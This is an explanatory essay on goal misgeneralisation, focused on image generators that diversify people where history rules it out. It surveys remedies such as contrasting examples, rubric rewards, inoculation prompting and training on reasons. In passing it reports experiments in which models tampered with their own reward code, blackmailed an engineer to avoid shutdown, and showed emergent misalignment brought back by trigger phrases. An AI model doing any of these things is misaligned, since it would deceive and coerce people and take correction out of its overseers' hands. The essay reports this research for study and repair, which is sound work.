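Specification failure can also lead to goal misgeneralisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an experiment in which researchers trained AI systems in environments that rewarded minor misbehaviour, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their rewards. The original rewards were wrong, but the spread to tampering depended on how the systems generalised. OpenAI's goblins seem to have had a similar mix of causes.

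When an error has mixed causes, developers may need more than one repair. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced changes to both training methods and system prompts. The tests are still useful here because they show how much of the error each repair removes. Without them, a developer can put a lot of effort into fixing the wrong component. If Google had treated Gemini's soldiers as hallucinations and trained Imagen 2 on more photographs from the 1940s, the images might have shown more accurate uniforms but still the wrong people.

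## Teaching a model where an objective applies

An image generator that learned "always diversify" from pictures of doctors needs evidence of where that objective stops applying. Developers can supply it through the training examples, the reward, the wording of the training prompts or an explanation of what the objective is for. They can also leave the model unchanged and handle doubtful requests differently as they arrive. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on language models rather than image generators, so we can partly only infer how well they would work for a diversity objective.

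### Contrasting examples

The obvious remedy is to add constrained prompts to the training data, ideally in matched pairs that differ mainly in whether the objective applies. One pair might be "a soldier" and "a German soldier in 1943". The developer rewards a varied set of pictures for the open prompt and historically plausible pictures for the constrained one. A generator that always diversifies then fails on half of the paired prompts, so training discourages that behaviour.

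Pairs can still teach a model the wrong limit. If every constrained prompt contains a year, the data also fit the rule "stop diversifying when there is a year". A generator that learned this rule would draw much the same person every time for "a nurse in Leeds in 2025" and a mixed group for "the Founding Fathers". The training set therefore needs dated prompts that leave the people open and undated prompts that constrain them. Much of the work is deciding who belongs in each constrained picture, which takes historical knowledge and is sometimes debatable.

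Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The safe recipes had apparently confined the bad behaviour to anything connected with the sea, rather than to recipes for fish. Similarly, if a generator's examples of when not to diversify people all come from European armies, it could learn the wrong limit and still diversify the court of a Chinese emperor.

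The form of the examples matters too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of plain conversations. The models then behaved badly in tests where they acted as agents with tools, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Adding tool definitions to the training conversations reduced this behaviour substantially, even though the requests didn't call for the tools. For image models, this suggests training on constrained prompts in several forms, such as short captions, long descriptions and crowd scenes.

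### Training a model to judge when groups differ

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, used contrasting examples to train difference awareness. They took questions from Wang and colleagues' benchmarks and had a model decide whether the right answer depends on recognising a difference between groups. The method has three steps:

1. A larger "teacher" model receives 4,800 questions with the correct verdicts and writes a short explanation of each. The smaller model learns to produce both the explanation and the verdict.
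2. An audit compares the smaller model's explanations before and after this training, on 1,624 other questions. A toxicity classifier flags explanations that have become worse, and a language model checks the flagged ones.
3. The teacher writes a safer explanation for each confirmed case. The smaller model trains on these along with the original examples.

The audit checks explanations because a model can reach the right verdict but give a harmful explanation for it. In the paper's example, a model correctly accepts that a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics for a post in religious education, but adds that Catholics "possess superior moral understanding". After the first step, the audit found that explanations had become more harmful on 435 questions, more than a quarter of the total.

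The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when equal treatment is right | 11.3% | 72.6% |
| Correct when a difference matters | 65.9% | 65.2% |
| Appropriate answers to 280 open-ended questions | 39.8% | 77.5% |
| Refusals on the same 280 questions | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| Harmful premises handled well | 69.3% | 90.0% |
| Abstentions on four safety test sets | 22.8% | 0% |

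Nearly all the improvement in verdicts came from questions that call for equal treatment. The original model gave no usable verdict 26.8% of the time, and otherwise nearly always decided that a difference mattered. DART taught the model to recognise when a difference does not matter, but did not make it better at identifying differences that do.

Refusals fell sharply, and the model also became better at handling harmful premises. The effect on requests that should be refused is less clear, because the four safety sets contain toxic language and statements about groups, not requests for dangerous help. They don't test whether a model that never abstains would still refuse to explain how to make a weapon. A classifier also rated the new answers as more hateful on two of the four sets. Pan and colleagues attribute most of this increase to classifier error, because people judged over 83% of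 the outputs in one failing subset to be harmless replies to hate speech or neutral mentions of a group.

Some of the other figures may be unreliable. The repair step trained the model on questions from the test set, so the later fall from 435 harmful cases to 119 partly measures how well it learned corrections it had already seen. This hardly affects the accuracy figures, since the gains came in the first step. But Wang and colleagues built their legal questions from only 66 scenarios of each kind, and Pan and colleagues don't describe keeping rewordings of a scenario together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Many test questions therefore probably resembled training questions closely. Wang and colleagues had intended the suite for evaluation, not training. The paper's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. It reports 65.1% on the descriptive questions and 97.0% on the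 normative ones, which would give about 81% overall, but the overall figure it gives is 68.8%.

DART training takes little compute at this scale, about four hours on one high-end graphics processor in addition to the teacher's work. Trying to avoid the harm from the outset, by giving the teacher a stricter instruction, was less successful. It cut the harmful cases from 435 to 182 but also lowered accuracy on the equal-treatment questions from 71.6% to 59.6%.

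### Rewards written for one prompt

Contrasting prompts help only if the reward treats them differently. One way to make sure of this is to write separate criteria for each training prompt. For "a doctor", the list might include sound anatomy, a plausible clinic and, across a batch of pictures, a range of people. For "a German soldier in 1943", it would include the right uniform and a person who could have served, with no mention of variety. A grader checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the picture meets:

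$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i a_i(x)\, c_i(x,y)}{\sum_i a_i(x)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if picture $y$ meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $a_i(x)$ is the weight of that criterion for prompt $x$. The weight on variety sets the scope of the objective, as $w(x)$ does, but someone now writes it down instead of leaving the model to infer it.

Even a small prompt set like the one for *Lens* would need thousands of such lists, so most developers would have a language model draft them. That model can make the same mistake the lists are meant to prevent, as a language model planning pictures sometimes did in Wan and colleagues' tests. Developers already combine rubrics with preference rewards for image models, but published evidence that prompt-specific criteria keep a diversity objective within its scope seems to be lacking.

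Auditing an existing reward, as OpenAI did to trace its goblins, takes fewer resources because it requires scoring but no training. For a diversity objective, a developer can score the same two pictures under both prompts of a matched pair. If the more varied picture scores 0.8 points higher under both "a soldier" and "a German soldier in 1943", the reward favours it regardless of the request. The audit finds only the features that somebody thinks to check.

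Researchers can use a language model to help decide what to check. Nait El Barj and Sautory trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in or near the upper right corner. They paused the training, showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 recorded runs and asked how the set-up might go wrong. In 80% of queries, its answer included the problem that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. They then had it compare pairs of runs from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and trained a reward model on its choices.

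The agent finished its training in the original mazes, but with the new reward. In seven versions of the experiment, which differed in how far the cheese moved during training, it became better at finding randomly placed cheese. It did not improve in a version where the cheese barely moved, because reaching the cheese and reaching the corner still required the same behaviour.

### Inoculation prompting

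In inoculation prompting, the developer edits the training prompts to include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes the model on the original outputs, and removes the instruction when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

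They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. A simplified model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a single number controls how likely a model is to use Spanish. Each Spanish example pushes that number up by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of Spanish before the update. If $p$ is 0.05 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction makes the push 19 times smaller.

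In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) include a test that resembles goal misgeneralisation. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict the scores of restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores and the others always had lower ones. Every score was right, but the model could predict them partly by checking for mentions of ambience. When the pattern was reversed in testing, this shortcut lowered its accuracy. Instructing the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience prevented most of that loss.

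The method adds no training examples, but the developer has to know which behaviour to name, and the wording can matter a great deal. In a test on excessive agreement with users, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution were correct. Changing its first word from "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend testing candidate instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that best produces the unwanted behaviour. In four of the five cases they examined, how well an instruction produced the behaviour correlated with how well it worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model had not been trained to follow instructions, and none of the candidates produced the behaviour.

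This is hard to apply to a diversity objective, because developers want to keep the behaviour for some requests. If every training prompt about doctors also included "show a range of people whatever the setting", the generator might learn to vary doctors only when given that instruction. The wording of the restaurant reviews reflected how much the customer had enjoyed the meal, which gave the model other evidence for the intended rule, but pictures of doctors give no such evidence about where variety should stop.

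Inoculation seems better suited to a dataset that already contains mistakes, such as rewritten prompts that put women in the US Senate of 1850. The developer could add to those examples alone an instruction to ignore history. Tan and colleagues did something similar with a dataset that was half Spanish and half French. When they inoculated only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

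### How inoculated behaviour returns

Later tests found that a trigger can still bring out the behaviour after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that made GPT-4.1 identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used a particular format. They inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, seven of the ten gave the answer at most 1% of the time. When they restored it, the rate was close to 100% in all but one model, which they had excluded because the inoculation failed. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. If image systems behave similarly, a request not to diversify a historical scene could trigger the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

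Training on its own outputs reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment on other questions, but the same change didn't reliably help Qwen3-32B. When the training instruction was restored, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to other questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, compared with 21.6% if a different model had written them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to contain the behaviour with an invented token instead of an ordinary phrase, but prompts that contained the token still increased misalignment, often even when they negated it.

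*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the trained behaviour when the model's internal activations for it are closer to those for the training instruction. The activations predicted this effect better than the text alone did. Developers could therefore use them to choose risky prompts for testing, much as Li, Dai and colleagues used distance from the training data to predict where misalignment would spread.

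Inoculation still has practical value. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) covers independent reinforcement-learning runs in which models learned to cheat on their tasks, and inoculation reduced the wider misalignment that followed. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared inoculation with adding examples of GPT-4.1 answering questions about itself to the training data. The added examples worked better but made the dataset 50% larger. The two methods together worked better than either alone and also reduced the leak.

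### Reasons as well as rules

A rule to vary the people in pictures doesn't specify whether it applies to a picture set in 1943, but the purpose of the rule can settle this. If the aim is to avoid treating one kind of person as the default, the rule doesn't apply when the request already determines who appears. Anthropic trains its models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour it wants from them and replaced a list of standalone principles. Anthropic explains that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to apply broad principles in new situations, though it accepts that specific rules can make their behaviour more predictable.

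In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training a model on artificial documents about the intended behaviour and the reasons for it before the usual fine-tuning. In a small demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B learned the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained the preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Both copies learned the preferences from identical examples, so the difference must have come from the explanations.

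The researchers then compared three versions of their document, all with the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, another added explanations, and the third added detailed subrules of about the same total length as the explanations. They tested the models as company email agents that could do harm to avoid being replaced. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing a model from twisting its rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against bare rules than against detailed ones.

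Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary training examples. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases in which an assistant passed up a chance to act unethically. Misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. But these responses came from a model with extra instructions, so they may have been better in other ways too. Pan and colleagues' results are consistent with this effect. Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while the full method with explanations raised it by 29.8.

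Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of teaching Claude its constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), however, found that when the next stage was reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, models made much less use of the motivations they had been taught. It concludes that the method works well alongside fully specified training but doesn't make up for structural gaps in training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, teaching a model a belief through documents did not stop misalignment from spreading, even though tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief.

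For a diversity objective, explanations would be most useful in a language model that rewrites prompts. The model could learn why the objective exists and use that purpose to judge a request for a pope or a Viking. An image generator trained on captions has no obvious way to learn from explanations. They also take some effort to prepare. Li, Wichers and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents, but fine-tuning then needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples for similar results.

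### Requests that remain ambiguous

Some requests will still be ambiguous. For "a nurse in a London hospital in 1955", the system could ask whether the user wants a typical ward or a particular person, or it could offer several pictures with a short note on how they differ. Asking makes sense when the expected harm from a wrong guess outweighs the inconvenience of the interruption. If a wrong picture is ten times as annoying as a question, the system should ask whenever it estimates more than a 10% chance that its best guess is wrong.

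Asking the user and offering a range of pictures both need limits. A system that asked about every picture would ask needless questions, as Gopher did when it asked "What's 6?". Offering a range doesn't help when the facts are settled, because including one plausible soldier doesn't correct the three inaccurate ones.

A system can also choose its instructions according to the request, as in the two-stage method for difference awareness, or add retrieved facts about who took part in an event. Pan and colleagues tested a version that first produces a verdict and then applies different instructions to each kind of question. This method depends on the verdict being correct, and it roughly doubles the computation needed to answer. On a model without their training, the instructions raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. On the trained model, applying the instructions to every question reduced accuracy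 slightly and raised refusals to 4.5%.

### A test plan for a diversity objective

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the test needs three kinds of prompt, each with its own score.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "a soldier" | How close the mix of people across many pictures comes to the target |
| Explicitly constrained | "a white soldier with a dog" | Share of pictures that contradict the stated attribute |
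| Implicitly constrained | "a German soldier in 1943" | Share of pictures showing someone the setting rules out |

Explicit and implicit constraints need separate scores because a generator can follow the word "white" and still miss what a date implies. Friedrich and colleagues found this kind of gap between "firewoman" and "pope". Prompts like the one about the London nurse have no single right answer, so they belong in a separate set, with several people judging the results.

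To find which component causes an error, the developer should run the same prompts on the model before and after fine-tuning, each time with any prompt rewriting switched on and then off. The following invented results give the share of prompts that pass.

| Kind of prompt | Number of prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 900 | 60% | 90% |
| Explicitly constrained | 80 | 98% | 97% |
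| Implicitly constrained | 20 | 97% | 70% |
| Average over all prompts | 1,000 | 63.8% | 90.2% |
| Average of the three rates | | 85.0% | 85.7% |

Failures on implicitly constrained prompts have risen tenfold, from 3% to 30%, yet both averages have improved. These prompts are too few to affect the overall average much, and in the average of the three rates, the gain on open-ended prompts outweighs the added failures. Wang and colleagues similarly advise against averaging across their benchmarks, because each represents a different context and set of values. Even an average within one kind of prompt can mislead. When Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data, misalignment rose on average but fell on some individual questions.

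The implicitly constrained set also has to be large enough. If a generator makes no mistakes in 20 independent pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 pictures without a mistake, spread over many periods and places.

Some of the periods and places in the test set should be absent from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios much like their test reduced misconduct in the test but not in a broader audit. The test set should also include requests that say "historically accurate" or "don't add diversity", since such phrases could trigger a tendency that training has hidden but not removed. The developer should set a pass mark for each kind of prompt before seeing any results, and should not release a model that misses any of them, even if it depicts a varied range of doctors.
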